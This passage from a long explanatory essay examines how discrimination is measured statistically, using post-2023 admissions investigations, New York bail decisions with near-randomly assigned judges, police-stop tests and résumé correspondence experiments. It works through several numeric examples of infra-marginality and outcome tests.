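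The ruling also changed what investigators look for. Before 2023, the experts argued about whether a college that acknowledged using race for other purposes also imposed a hidden penalty. Colleges now say they do not use race at all, and the government wants to know whether that is true.

### The federal admissions survey

In an August 2025 memorandum, President Trump told the Education Department to collect much more information about admissions. The department created the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), which adds to the statistics that colleges already report. Colleges must report how many people applied, were admitted and enrolled, by race and sex, along with information on grades, test scores and family income. They must also supply figures for earlier years.

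There is a good case for collecting such data. Arcidiacono and colleagues say that research on discrimination against Asian American applicants is scarce mainly because universities guard their admissions data. They say the lawsuit provided unprecedented access. Applicants and taxpayers have an interest in knowing whether colleges follow the 2023 ruling. If a college's acceptance rates at a given test score differed greatly by race before the ruling and did not change after it, that would be a good reason to investigate further.

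Critics object to the burden of reporting and doubt the quality of the results. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 people who work with colleges' institutional data. *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome* (Alonso, 2026) reports from this research that fewer than one in five institutions had all the data they needed. About two-thirds spent at least the 200 hours the Education Department had anticipated. Unclear definitions and trouble correcting errors made the work harder. Unclear definitions can also make colleges' figures hard to compare, because two colleges may have counted different things under the same heading.

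Seventeen states sued, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Boston blocked enforcement of the survey against their public colleges. He thought the government probably had the authority to collect the data but had rushed the process and had not dealt properly with the colleges' objections. The courts granted the 2026 injunctions because of such procedural failings and have not ruled on whether the figures could prove discrimination. The government could request the same figures in a more careful survey.

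The government has also sought information from individual colleges. A federal judge dismissed its suit for certain Harvard admissions records on 2 November 2026 but allowed the government to file again (Quinn, 2026, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now*).

The survey can produce a table of acceptance rates by academic tenth like the one from the Harvard trial, and such a table would draw attention to Harvard. But the two experts had that table and hundreds of other variables for every applicant, and they still disagreed. Because the survey reports totals for groups, it cannot settle what those individual records left open, but it can help investigators decide which colleges to examine.

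### The Justice Department's accusations

The Justice Department has already gone further than the survey by obtaining records of individual applicants. Since May 2026 it has accused a series of medical and law schools of favouring Black and Hispanic applicants over white and Asian ones. It bases most of these accusations on a comparison of test scores and grades among the people each school admitted.

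The department's letters include *United States’ April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), to Yale's medical school; *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), to the medical school at UC San Diego; and *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), to Duke's law school. They give these median scores for people admitted to the classes that entered in 2025:

| School | Test | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
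|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale medicine | MCAT | 518 | 517 | 524 | 524 |
| UC San Diego medicine | MCAT | 510 | 510 | 519 | 516 |
| Duke law | LSAT | 166 | 171 | 173 | 173 |

The department also estimates how race affected an applicant's chances. It told Yale that a Black applicant's odds of getting an interview were up to 29 times those of an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. It told Duke that a Black applicant's probability of admission was about 3.5 times that of an equally strong Asian applicant. At San Diego it compared overall acceptance rates, which in 2025 were 5.1 percent for Black applicants and 2.0 percent for white applicants.

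The evidence against other schools is similar. Fortune's *Highly qualified White, Asian, and other students were denied admission* (2026) reports that Black students admitted to UCLA's medical school in 2024 had an average grade of 3.72, against 3.83 for white students. At UC Davis, the Justice Department found that 93 percent of the white and certain Asian students admitted scored at least as high on the MCAT as the average Black student admitted. In October, the Justice Department (2026) accused UCLA's law school of rejecting white and Asian applicants with the same LSAT scores as Black and Hispanic applicants it accepted. That month it also accused Ohio State's medical school of racial discrimination in admissions, according to The College Fix's *Ohio State medical school discriminates based on race with ‘side door’ admissions* (2026).

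Several of the universities have rejected the findings. UCLA's medical school told Higher Ed Dive that it admits students on merit after a comprehensive review of each applicant. UC Davis strongly disagreed that its practices were discriminatory, according to Insurance Journal's *DOJ Accuses UC Davis School of Medicine of Racial Discrimination in Admissions* (2026). George Washington University's president, Granberg, replied to a letter about its medical school in *A Message Regarding the U.S. Department of Justice Inquiry* (2026), calling the conclusions incorrect and saying legal processes limited what the university could share. Duke said it was reviewing the findings and remained committed to following the law, according to TaxProf Blog's *Justice Department Accuses Duke Law School of Racial Discrimination in Admissions* (2026).

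These replies do not explain the figures, and the department says that San Diego did not explain the score gaps when asked. The findings are the department's own conclusions, not court judgments. In its letters, the department proposes voluntary agreements and says it will sue if negotiations fail. The dispute over UCLA's medical school is already in federal court, according to Duke Law's *University of California Los Angeles US DOJ investigation of medical school*.

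### Why one cutoff can produce different averages

A gap between the average scores of admitted students does not show that a school used different standards. Suppose that a school accepts everyone who scores at least 70 on a test and considers nothing else. Two groups of 1,000 people apply:

| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 20 | Accepted |
| 80 | 200 | 60 | Accepted |
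| 70 | 100 | 120 | Accepted |
| 60 | 500 | 800 | Rejected |

The school accepts 500 people from Group 1, with an average score of 82 and a median of 80. It accepts 200 from Group 2, with an average of 75 and a median of 70. Four-fifths of the people accepted from Group 1 score above the average for those accepted from Group 2. The school applied the same cutoff to everyone, even though a comparison of averages would suggest that it favoured Group 2.

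This is the problem of infra-marginality. To learn whether a school applies the same standard to two groups, we need to compare the people who only just got in. An average also includes people who cleared the cutoff easily, and one group may have more of them. The gaps in grades at UCLA's medical school, in MCAT scores at UC Davis and in median scores at Yale could all arise this way, so on their own they are weak evidence of a double standard.

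Other figures are harder to explain with a single cutoff. Under one, we would usually expect a group with lower scores among those accepted to have a lower acceptance rate too, as Group 2 does in the example. At San Diego, accepted Black applicants had lower scores, but Black applicants had a higher acceptance rate. At Duke, the median LSAT score of rejected white applicants in 2025 was 168, above the median of 166 for accepted Black applicants. If Duke used a single LSAT cutoff, every rejected applicant would have scored lower than every accepted one.

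Duke's results therefore show that it does not admit students by a single LSAT cutoff, but no one claims that it does. Law schools also consider grades, essays, experience and background, so they will reject some applicants with the same test score as others they accept, within every racial group as well as between groups. The Justice Department says UCLA's decisions on applicants with equal scores show that some of those it rejected would have been admitted "if they were black or Hispanic", but the scores alone do not establish that.

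It is more useful to compare the acceptance rates of applicants with equal credentials. Duke's 3.5-fold difference is large. If a single yes-or-no factor other than race explained it, that factor would have to be at least 3.5 times as common among Black applicants as among Asian applicants with the same LSAT scores and grades. For example, 35 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of Asian applicants might have it, and Duke might accept only those who do. That is a demanding condition, although several smaller differences could combine to have the same effect. The department says that the preferences persisted after Duke gave more weight to factors such as being the first in a family to attend college, but the only variables the department names in its model are LSAT scores, grades and race.

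Yale's figure of 29 sounds more dramatic because it is a ratio of odds. If an Asian applicant's chance of an interview were 20 percent, 29 times the odds would mean a chance of 88 percent, just over four times as high. If the chance were 2 percent, the same odds ratio would mean 37 percent. The department calls its review preliminary, and "as much as" suggests that 29 is the largest of several estimates. Its letter omits the other estimates, the variables in the model and the margin of error. Even so, the figure is too large to dismiss. Arcidiacono's Harvard model implies a larger ratio, about 70, between Black and Asian American men from backgrounds that were not disadvantaged, and Harvard openly considered race at the time.

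### Neutral criteria and the reasons for choosing them

The "hardship" criterion in the San Diego case raises the same problem as Harvard's personal rating. The medical school sorts applicants into three groups by test scores and grades, then marks those who have overcome hardship. If hardship is a genuine reason to admit someone, an analyst should compare applicants with the same level of it, but if the school uses it to identify Black and Hispanic applicants, that comparison hides any preference for them.

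Here the government has evidence from outside the admissions data. In June 2023, the school's admissions director wrote that about 550 applicants from underrepresented minorities would fall into the lowest group under a new system. "Because of this", he recommended that the school "purposely select some students" from that group. He later proposed giving priority to applicants with hardship or disadvantage. Before the 2023 ruling, the school openly set lower minimum scores for these minorities. Afterwards it set the same minimums for everyone, but reviewers could still see applicants' race in the next two admissions cycles.

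The emails are better evidence of motive than any difference in median scores, because they link the new procedure to its expected racial effect. They do not show that a reviewer treated two applicants with equal hardship differently, and a poor white applicant could also benefit from the hardship criterion. The San Diego evidence therefore supports the claim that the school chose a proxy for race more strongly than the claim that it used race itself in each decision. The department argues that both are illegal, citing the Supreme Court's warning that universities may not use essays or "other means" to restore the practices it banned.

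Documents can be ambiguous too. The Justice Department faults Duke for a policy that lets reviewers consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling expressly allows this, provided that universities judge the applicant as an individual. The policy alone does not show whether Duke's reviewers stayed within that limit when they used the essays.

### Evidence that could settle more

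Individual records are the obvious place to start, because they show combinations of grades, scores and background that separate totals for each characteristic hide. Researchers can get some of these records without a lawsuit. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023), for example, analyses 685,709 applications by 292,795 Asian American and white students. The Justice Department already holds individual records from several schools. If it published its models in full and let outside analysts test them on records stripped of identifying details, readers could see how much the estimates depend on the choice of variables. Analysts could also use an outcome test, which compares how borderline applicants from different groups fare after admission.

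A useful dataset would also record who read each file, what the reader knew about the applicant's race, and which marks the reader gave before any committee discussion. If files were assigned to readers at random, researchers could use these records to identify a reader who was unusually harsh on Asian Americans, but not to detect a stereotype that all the readers shared.

Blinded re-reading could detect a shared stereotype. A college would remove names and other signs of race from old files and ask new readers to give each applicant a personal rating. It would state the applicant's race on a random half of the files, a form of label randomisation. Using old files would avoid having to invent applicants in enough detail for an experiment, which Arcidiacono and colleagues considered impractical.

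Harvard's figures can be used to estimate how large such a study would need to be. If knowledge of race accounted for the whole gap in personal ratings, hiding race should raise the share of Asian Americans with a high rating from 17.6 to about 21.3 percent. By the usual formula, a college would need about 1,900 Asian American files in each half of the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase, and Harvard received more than enough every year.

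If the ratings rose when race was hidden, that would be strong evidence that knowing applicants' race had led readers to lower them. If they did not, the gap could still come from biased letters by teachers and counsellors, or from a real difference in what applicants wrote. Removing every clue would be hard, because an essay about a family's immigration may be both a clue to race and the best evidence of character in the file. Researchers could ask the new readers to guess each applicant's race to learn how well the blinding had worked.

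## Bail decisions and the near-random assignment of judges

Many American courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, which Berkeley never did with applicants and departments. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until the case ends, so the acceptance rate here is the release rate. In New York City, judges rotate through day and night shifts in five county courthouses. Defendants usually have their hearing soon after arrest, and which judge they will get is hard to predict.

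*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) studies 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges. Before trial, 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants went free, either without conditions or after paying bail. The gap is 7.2 percentage points, or 6.8 after adjusting for the court and the time of the hearing. The paper attributes 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62 percent, to unequal release rates among white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime before the case ends.

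### What near-random assignment secures

Chance largely determines who hears a case, so judges who work the same shifts in the same court see similar defendants. If one of them releases 85 percent and another 65 percent, the difference comes from the judges. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendants' age, charges and criminal history predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no statistically significant relationship overall.

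Random assignment determines which judge a defendant gets, but not whom the police arrest, so it does not make white and Black defendants comparable. If Black defendants are more likely to miss court, for whatever reason, even a fair judge might release a smaller share of them. The department lottery has the same limitation for comparing men and women.

Random assignment also does not reveal what detained defendants would have done if released. Someone in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a new crime on the street, so the records show misconduct only for those who were released. An analyst therefore cannot simply pick out white and Black defendants of equal risk and compare their release rates.

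### Comparing people of equal risk

Arnold and colleagues get around this by estimating each group's average risk, which is the share of its members who would commit misconduct if everyone went free. An invented court with 1,000 defendants from each group shows why this is enough:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |
| Released and committed misconduct | 160 (20% of those released) | 175 (25% of those released) |
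| Released and committed none | 640 | 525 |
| Average risk | 25% | 35% |

Defendants are risky here if they would commit misconduct when released, and safe if they would not. An average risk of 25 percent means 250 of the white defendants are risky and 750 are safe. The court released 160 of the risky ones, or 64 percent, and 640 of the safe ones, or 85 percent. Among Black defendants, 350 are risky and 650 are safe, and the court released 50 percent of the risky and 81 percent of the safe. We can calculate these rates without knowing which detained defendants were risky.

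White defendants therefore have a lead of 14 points among the risky and 4.6 points among the safe. Arnold and colleagues combine the two gaps by weighting them by the shares of risky and safe people among all defendants, here 30 and 70 percent:

```
0.30 × 14 + 0.70 × 4.6 = 7.4 points
```

7.4 points of the 10-point gap remain when we compare people of equal risk. The other 2.6 points reflect the difference in average risk.

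If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk, because those defendants are a fair sample. No real judge is that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from those who come closest. Suppose that judges in the invented court who release 80 percent of white defendants see misconduct in 20 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 22.5 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 25 percent when everyone is released. For Black defendants, the misconduct rate might be 25 percent for judges who release 70 percent and 30 percent for judges who release 85 percent, so the line would reach 35 percent.

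The answer is sensitive to this step. If Black defendants' average risk were 25 percent, the same as white defendants', the whole 10-point gap would remain. If it were 45 percent, only about 2 points of the gap would remain.

### How much depends on the extrapolation

Arnold and colleagues tried three ways of extending the trend in the New York data:

| Method | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Gap at equal risk, in points | Share of the 6.8-point gap |
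|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 | 79% |
| Local line, which gives the most lenient judges more weight | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 | 62% |

They preferred the local line, which is the most flexible method and gives the smallest gap. If its figure for white defendants is right, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6 percent for the gap to disappear.

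Researchers can also calculate bounds on the average risk without extrapolating. Suppose a judge releases 90 percent of white defendants, and 22.5 percent of those released commit misconduct. Then at least 20.25 percent of the judge's white defendants are risky. Nothing is known about the 10 percent in jail, so the average risk lies between 20.25 and 30.25 percent. The same calculation gives a range for every judge, and since all the judges see comparable defendants, the true average must lie in all of the ranges.

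In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) applied this reasoning to the New York judges. They put the average risk between 28.1 and 39.2 percent for white defendants and between 32.3 and 43.5 percent for Black defendants. The gap at equal risk is then between 4.0 and 8.2 percentage points, or between 1.0 and 9.6 points after allowing for sampling error. The finding that white defendants had an advantage therefore does not depend on the choice of curve, but it does require that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This assumption allows the judge to be used as an instrument for release.

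These bounds are much tighter than those for Berkeley, where each department decided on only a minority of the university's applicants. The New York judges decided on everyone who came before them and released most of them, so information is missing only for the minority they did not release.

The judges' release rates are estimates, because judges work in different courts and at different times. A judge with an adjusted release rate above 90 percent may have released a smaller share of an unusually risky group of defendants. Both analyses rely on a simple adjustment that assumes courts and times shift every judge's decisions in a similar way. When Arnold and colleagues used more flexible adjustments, their estimates were similar, but some were too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

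Differences in skill are another difficulty. Two judges may both release 80 percent of defendants, but one may be better at identifying the risky ones and so see less misconduct. Many studies of randomly assigned judges assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. Arnold and colleagues tested this assumption on their data and rejected it.

Their extrapolation does not need that assumption, but it can still be wrong if skill and leniency are related. If the most lenient judges were also the most skilled, the people they released would behave unusually well, and a straight line could underestimate the average risk. In a simple model, Arnold and colleagues show that a straight line works if average skill is the same at every level of leniency, and a quadratic curve works if average skill changes at a constant rate as leniency increases. The bounds from Kolesár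 and colleagues hold however skill varies.

### Comparing the outcomes of those released

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler check, the outcome test, which examines what people do after they are accepted. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have held Black applicants to a higher standard. In bail decisions, the test would suggest discrimination against Black defendants if those released committed misconduct less often than released white defendants.

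In New York, the misconduct rate was 33.2 percent among released Black defendants and 26.6 percent among released white defendants. Someone applying a simple outcome test would conclude that judges had been too lenient with Black defendants.

That conclusion is unreliable because the averages include clear-cut cases, a problem called infra-marginality. Arnold and colleagues estimate the risk of the defendants whom judges only just released, using a statistical model of how judges form and act on their impressions of risk. The estimated misconduct rate in this borderline group is 65.1 percent for white defendants and 57.6 percent for Black defendants. Judges were apparently willing to take a greater risk on white defendants, the opposite of what the simple test suggests. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance and depends on the model.

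Even a perfect comparison of borderline cases would miss some discrimination. If Black defendants were riskier on average, a judge who releases everyone with an estimated risk below 60 percent might raise the estimates for Black defendants for that reason. Borderline defendants of both groups would then have the same misconduct rate, even though the judge had used race. American law forbids bail judges to practice this kind of discrimination, called statistical discrimination, even if race helps to predict misconduct.

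Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose combining the outcome test with a comparison of acceptance rates. Under their test, a group counts as discriminated against only if its acceptance rate is lower than the other group's and its accepted members do better. They prove that this conclusion is correct under one main assumption, which is that as the estimated chance of success rises, one group's share of the people with that chance consistently rises or consistently falls.

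The proof begins with a lender who does not hold Black applicants to a higher standard. Under the assumption, one group has better prospects than the other, both overall and among people above any given cutoff. If Black applicants have better prospects, they will get loans at least as often as white applicants. If they have worse prospects, those who get loans will repay no more often than white borrowers. Either way, Black applicants cannot have both a lower acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate, so finding both shows that the lender held them to a higher standard.

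The assumption can fail if one group is harder to assess than the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It accepts 50 percent of one group, and 62 percent of those accepted repay. It accepts 38 percent of the other group, and 67 percent of those accepted repay. The combined test wrongly indicates discrimination against the second group. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination.

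They then applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Here the decision is whether to search someone, and a search succeeds if it finds contraband. If officers search a group more often but find contraband less often, they are probably searching its members on weaker evidence. The test indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

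The combined test is inconclusive for the New York judges because Black defendants had a lower release rate, but those released had a higher misconduct rate. The test needs only four percentages and no random assignment, but it often cannot detect discrimination when average risk differs between groups.

### Records that begin after a biased step

The California records cover only people whom officers had already stopped. If officers stop Black people on weaker grounds, the stopped Black and white people are not comparable, and this can hide discrimination in what happens after the stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo made this argument about the use of force in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020).

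Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people walk past a group of officers, and that 100 in each group give serious grounds for suspicion. The officers stop all of those, along with some people who give only slight grounds:

| Grounds for suspicion | White people stopped | Officers used force | Black people stopped | Officers used force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 55 (55%) |
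| Slight | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 45 (15%) |
| All stops | 200 | 50 (25%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

Officers were more likely to use force against Black people than against white people at both levels of suspicion. Yet they used force in a quarter of the stops of each group, which looks like equal treatment, because they made many extra stops of Black people on slight grounds, and those stops seldom led to force. Of the people who walked past, twice as many Black people as white people experienced force.

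Gaebler and co-authors replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still study the later decision on its own. In the example, an analyst who knows the grounds for each stop can compare people stopped on the same grounds, 55 with 40 percent and 15 with 10 percent, and find the discrimination in the use of force. This works if the records include every factor that affects the use of force and differs between the Black and white people who were stopped. A critic can reply that an officer who stops people on weak grounds may not record those grounds honestly.

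The two sides also emphasise different quantities. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) explains that the overall effect of race on the risk of police force is hard to estimate from stop records alone, so later studies turned to the effect among people who had been stopped. It warns that discrimination in the decision to stop someone may be the largest part of the problem. In the example, there were 50 more cases of force against Black people than against white people. If officers had stopped only as many Black people as white people on slight grounds, 30 of those 50 cases would not have happened. Researchers cannot work this out from the stop records, which do not include the number of people who walked past.

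The bail records begin with an arrest, which may also be biased. Arnold and colleagues take the arrested population as given and measure only the disparity that arises at the bail hearing. If the police arrest many low-risk Black people, the average risk of Black defendants falls, and the method accounts for this. But it does not count the wrongful arrests as discrimination.

Biased policing could also distort the measure of misconduct. If the police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants who commit new crimes, the records exaggerate how risky Black defendants are compared with white ones, and the method underestimates discrimination by judges. Arnold and colleagues found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates as misconduct, a measure less prone to this problem. Missed court dates are also the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

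### Whether equal risk is the right comparison

A judge cannot see which defendants are risky and must rely on features such as the charge and the criminal record. Suppose a judge releases everyone with a short record and detains everyone with a long one. Suppose also that, among both white and Black defendants, 20 percent of people with short records and 60 percent of people with long records would commit misconduct if released. The only difference between the two groups is that 80 percent of white defendants have short records, compared with 60 percent of Black defendants.

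| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate, everyone | 80% | 60% |
| Release rate, risky defendants | 57% | 33% |
| Release rate, safe defendants | 89% | 75% |

This judge ignores race and relies on a feature that predicts misconduct equally well in both groups. Yet if the groups are the same size, the method of Arnold and colleagues attributes 17 of the 20 points to the judge's decisions. By Bohren and colleagues' definitions, this is total discrimination, with low risk as the qualification, but not direct discrimination.

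An earlier version of the bail study by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), also called *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attributed about two-thirds of the gap to "racial discrimination". The abstract of the published article attributes that share to the "disparate impact" of release decisions, which is less likely to suggest that judges must have used race.

The case for the broad definition rests on bail's narrow legal purpose, to release most people while limiting misconduct. A safe defendant with a long record therefore has as good a claim to release as a safe defendant with a short one. If Black people have longer records because the police watch them more closely, a judge who relies on records passes that disadvantage on. The Griggs ruling on diploma requirements likewise concerned the effect of a rule that applied to everyone.

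The objection to it is that judges can act only on what they know. To equalise the release rates of safe defendants in the example, the judge would have to release some Black defendants with long records while detaining white defendants with similar records, or detain some white defendants with short records. Either would be direct discrimination. Arnold and colleagues simulated separate release quotas for each race and found that these could almost eliminate the average disparate impact, but they did not address whether such quotas would be legal.

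Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) argues that statistics cannot settle this kind of disagreement. Calling two people of different races "similar" is a moral judgement about which differences should count. Each time an analyst treats another consequence of racial inequality as a separate factor, the remaining "direct effect" of race shrinks, and may eventually vanish even though nobody has learned anything new about the causes. An analyst studying bail therefore has to decide whether a long criminal record is a fair reason for detention before deciding whether to adjust for it.

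That choice makes a modest difference in New York, where adjusting for defendants' charges, criminal history and other recorded characteristics reduces the gap at equal risk from 4.2 to 3.5 points. Most of the disparity therefore does not come from these characteristics, although judges may have responded to others missing from the data.

The statistical model also suggests that the New York judges differed from the invented judge who ignores race. In the model, the gap is 4.7 points, and it would have disappeared or reversed if judges had accepted the same level of risk for both groups. But the model cannot show that judges deliberately used race. They might, for example, have been too harsh on a type of charge that is more common among Black defendants and does not predict misconduct.

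### Algorithms trained on court records

An algorithm that receives no information about race resembles the judge who considers only criminal records. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extended their method to algorithms that recommend whether to release a defendant. They tested a machine-learning system on New York data that did not include race or ethnicity. It recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used risk-assessment tool, had a similar disparity.

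Testing an algorithm requires information about people whom the judges detained, because the algorithm may recommend releasing some of them. The court records do not show whether those people would have committed misconduct if released. Near-random assignment also helps with this problem, because a lenient judge releases many of the people a stricter judge would have detained. Arnold and colleagues can extrapolate across judges to estimate how an algorithm treats risky and safe defendants in each group.

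The missing outcomes can also distort what an algorithm learns. Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only if a relative in court promises to bring them back, and the data don't mention this promise. The released people with long records will then be unusually reliable, and an algorithm trained on them will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) use the same variation between judges to correct algorithms as well as test them. They measure how much the information given to an algorithm differs by race among people with the same potential for misconduct, and remove those differences. In the New York data, this eliminated discrimination as they define it. The new algorithms also predicted misconduct more accurately, because they corrected for the missing outcomes of detained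 defendants.

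## Job applications with randomly assigned names

Even when judges are randomly assigned to defendants, Black and white defendants have real histories that differ on average. Researchers who study hiring can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. In a correspondence experiment, they write fictitious applications, randomly assign a name to each, send them to real employers and count the callbacks. The callback rate serves as the acceptance rate. Random assignment makes the applications under Black and white names equally good on average. This is the same label randomisation as in the invented university, but with real employers.

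### The classic experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. They adapted résumés that real job seekers had posted online and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

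The researchers took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not recognise them as Black names, even though both are much more common among Black people.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 |
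| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.3 |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.1 |

Applications with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. On average, an extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by 0.4 percentage points, so a white-sounding name raised it about as much as eight more years of experience.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also concluded that better credentials helped white applicants more, but the evidence for this is weaker. A stronger résumé added 2.3 points for white names and 0.5 for Black names. The 1.8-point difference between those gains has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

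Of 1,323 employers, 1,103 called nobody. Among the other 220, 111 favoured the white names, 46 favoured the Black names and 63 treated them equally. An employer who called only Greg may have preferred his résumé. Because the names were assigned at random, such preferences would favour white and Black names about equally often, so they cannot explain a split of 111 to 46.

### Differences between large employers

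An experiment that sends each employer four résumés can detect discrimination in a labour market but not at a particular company. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) therefore reports an experiment that applied to the same companies many times, sending 83,643 applications to 108 large firms between 2019 and 2021. The aim was to cover 125 entry-level vacancies per firm, each in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications, in pairs with one Black and one white name.

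Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other characteristics on the applications. Applicants with white names were therefore about 9 percent more likely to be contacted, compared with 50 percent in the earlier experiment. The relative gap was smaller mainly because these employers contacted many more applicants, and the two experiments' results are closer in percentage points.

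Firms varied widely around this average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method expected to include about one firm wrongly. At those firms, Black applicants faced discrimination in at least 20 percent of the jobs, so the pattern was not due to just one or two local managers.

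The average was even more misleading for sex, because men and women had almost the same contact rate overall even though some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Opposite biases can cancel in a pooled figure, as Bickel and colleagues warned about Berkeley's departments. With their strict limit on false alarms, Kline and colleagues could identify only one firm that discriminated by sex, a clothing retailer biased against men.

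The racial gap was smaller at more profitable firms, federal contractors and firms where callbacks came from a central office. This does not show that centralising recruitment would reduce discrimination, because the experimenters randomised names, not personnel policies, and firms with central offices may differ in many other ways. The result for federal contractors also differs across studies, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found a somewhat larger gap among them.

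Evidence also conflicts on whether the type of job matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no clear differences between occupations. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), Braun, Bushnell and colleagues sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates and found that callback gaps vary systematically with the type of job. They propose that employers discriminate more when they rely on subjective impressions instead of qualifications they can verify.

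### Grading the firms

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline and colleagues, 2024) named the companies and graded 97 of them. Ranking firms by their raw gaps would have produced many mistakes. With 500 applications under each kind of name and a contact rate of 24 percent, the gap at one firm would have a standard error of about 2.7 points if the responses were independent, which is larger than the average gap. Sending matched pairs to the same vacancy reduces the error but does not remove it.

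Kline and colleagues combined each firm's result with what the whole experiment showed about how much firms differ. They then decided when the evidence was good enough to give one firm a worse grade than another. They treated a wrong ordering as four times as costly as a right ordering was valuable. If p is the probability that firm X discriminates more than firm Y, ranking X as worse is worthwhile when:

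```
(1/4) × p  >  1 − p,    which means    p > 0.8
```

When comparing only two firms, Kline and colleagues would declare a tie unless they were at least 80 percent sure how to rank them. The method produced only three grades when applied to all the firms together. White applicants received 24 percent more contacts than Black applicants at firms with the worst grade, and 3 percent more at firms with the best. Kline and colleagues expect the grades to put 3.9 percent of all pairs of firms in the wrong order.

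Adding information about each firm's industry makes the grades more informative. The number of firms with the worst grade rises from two to nine, and the grades account for 70 percent of the estimated variation between firms, up from 25 percent. But a firm's grade then depends partly on how its competitors behaved. A fair employer in an industry with large gaps could get a worse grade than its own record justifies.

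WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that racial bias was less common in food stores, food products, freight and wholesale, and mentions Kroger, FedEx and Sysco among others. Kline and colleagues say their estimates are not a legal finding against any company, but that regulators could use them to choose which companies to investigate.

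### What the experiment identifies

A correspondence experiment identifies the average effect of the name on callbacks, for the employers and applications in the experiment, without requiring a model of how employers reason. If employers ranked applications without regard to race, randomly assigned Black and white names would have equal callback rates apart from chance, whatever other applications the employers received.

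The effect does not show the employer's motive. Bertrand and Mullainathan consider an employer who wants its interviewees to match the racial mix of the population. If a large share of its applicants are Black, each Black applicant would have a lower chance of an interview. Such an employer would still be using race. Bertrand and Mullainathan think this explanation is unlikely, partly because the gap was about the same in management jobs, for which relatively few Black people apply.

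The result also applies only to the kinds of applications the researchers sent. Many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, and many people find work through friends rather than advertisements. Kline and colleagues add that employers may discriminate against applicants with other levels of qualification, or at later stages of hiring.

The racial gap in callbacks can differ from the gap in job offers. If employers who call fewer Black applicants also reject more of them after the interview, the callback gap understates the gap in offers. If only the least prejudiced employers call Black applicants, those applicants may do relatively well at interview, and the callback gap could overstate the gap in offers. Bohren and colleagues asked 107 hiring managers in the automotive industry what share of callbacks would lead to an offer, and found only a small, statistically insignificant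 difference by race. This suggests that the callback gap leads to a gap in offers too, but managers' answers are weaker evidence than a record of their decisions.

### Groups with different spreads

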